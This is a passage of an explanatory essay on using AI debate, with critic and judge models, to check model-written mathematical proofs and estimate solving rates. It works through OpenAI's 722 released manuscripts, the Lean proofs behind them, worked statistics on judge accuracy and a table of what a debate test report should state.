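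Testers can avoid this problem by using questions that someone will later resolve. They record the verdicts in advance and score them when the answers become available. First Proof would have suited this method, because its creators kept their solutions encrypted until 13 February 2026. The Sociable reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two proofs held up under expert review. The models' confidence was therefore a poor guide to which proofs were correct, and a judge who rejected the bad ones would have provided information that their confidence did not.

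A handful of problems can't establish a low false acceptance rate. A judge who correctly rejected all eight bad proofs in a test could still have a false acceptance rate as high as 31%. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review, so scoring the verdicts takes experts' time. The open questions that people resolve first may also be easier than the ones that remain.

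Using critics from different model families should reduce shared mistakes, and the tester can measure by how much. If two critics each miss 20% of known errors and their mistakes are independent, 4% of the errors will get past both. If 15% get past both, the second critic adds little.

Judges should also be free to answer "undecided". Suppose a judge accepts 60% of right answers, rejects 10% and leaves 30% undecided, and accepts 8% of wrong answers, rejects 60% and leaves 32% undecided. If 30% of the answers are right, an accepted answer is right 76% of the time, compared with 59% for the judge who had to choose. An undecided answer is right 29% of the time, so the tester knows about as much as before the debate. However, 31% of the questions get no verdict. The tester has to include them in the report, because otherwise the solving rate would cover only the questions the judge found easy.

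Finally, the tester should report how often the judge, without the debate, accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, because judges can be biased in opposite directions. When Elasky and colleagues showed judges only the problem and the proposed answer, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject right answers, while the Qwen and Gemini judges in the other successful pairings tended to accept wrong ones. With human judges, the tester can follow Carro and colleagues and ask each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before the debate starts.

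### What debate could add to 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which the model worked on roughly 4,000 problems. Many results came with a proof in Lean, a proof assistant, and OpenAI warned that those without one could contain errors.

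Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts.

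The checking was still far from complete in late November. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had not yet passed review. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says he doesn't know whether anyone understands that proof, even though it simplifies his own work.

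When a written claim has a Lean proof, the question left to debate is whether the formal version matches the claim. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem.

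Debate might work well for checking whether a paper matches its code. One model would defend the match, the other would look for a definition or an assumption that differs, and the judge would only have to compare two short passages. The judge would still need to know enough mathematics to see whether a difference matters. Debate would be less help in deciding how important a result is. For example, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post from November 2026, notes that the reviewers of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof mainly checked whether the Lean version agreed with the written claims, and disputes that the result solves half of the associated prize problem.

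Debate could help decide which results without a Lean proof experts should read first. Suppose 400 manuscripts have no Lean proof and 90% of them are right. The judge from the earlier example would reject 30 of the 40 faulty ones and 54 of the 360 sound ones. Experts could then find three-quarters of the faulty manuscripts by reading 84 of the 400. A rejected manuscript would still have a 64% chance of being right, so a rejection should lead to a closer look, not a withdrawal. These figures are only illustrative, and the judge might do much worse on research mathematics.

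The critic would also have to name a specific flaw. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, which it dismissed as "a serious hallucination". That objection gives the judge nothing to check. The critic must also be better than the judge at spotting errors, and a publicly available model may not be good enough if a stronger, unreleased model wrote the proof.

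Even if experts confirmed every manuscript, the fraction of problems the model solved would still be unknown. Neither 372 families divided by 4,000 problems (about 9%) nor 722 manuscripts divided by 4,000 (18%) gives that fraction. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems, and one problem can lead to several manuscripts. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model came up with some of the problems itself, in which case it would be unclear which problems to count. Debating the published manuscripts can't supply this missing information, so a tester would need a random sample of all the problems, including the failures.

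A verdict on a proof also doesn't show how the model produced it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland says such claims should count as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. The model's failure to solve some problems doesn't show that it can't solve them, since more computing time or better prompts might have helped.

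OpenAI supported its claims with Lean proofs and its own checks. Debate research by laboratories and institutes has mostly had aims other than certifying that a model has a capability. The studies by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, by Anthropic, and by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute don't use a debate verdict for that purpose.

### What to report

A report of a debate test should state which claim it makes and give readers enough information to repeat the calculation. The table gives an example for a solving rate, using the numbers from the running example and some invented details.

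| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| How the tester chose the questions | 400 drawn at random from a fixed set, with none dropped afterwards |
| How hard the model tried | Best of 16 drafts, with the prompts, computing time and any human help listed |
| Who argued and who judged | A critic from a different developer, and a judge who had not seen the questions before |
| Verdicts | 172 accepted, 228 rejected, none undecided |
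| Acceptance rates on known answers | 85 of 100 right answers and 25 of 100 wrong ones |
| The same judge without the debate | 80 of 100 right answers and 40 of 100 wrong ones |
| Where the known answers came from | The same field, with half of the wrong answers planted and half from the model itself |
| Corrected solving rate | 30%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 43% |
| Expert check of accepted answers | 12 of 20 right, chosen at random |

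For a claim about a single answer, the report should also give the assumed starting share and show how the result changes with other values. For a claim of inability, it should give the highest solving rate the test can't exclude and describe what the tester did to get the model to perform as well as it could.

The expert check tests whether the acceptance rates carried over to the new questions. If they did, about 12 of the 20 accepted answers (59%) should be right. In the harder case described earlier, where the judge accepted almost the same share of answers but the model solved only 10% of the questions, the experts would find three or four right answers.
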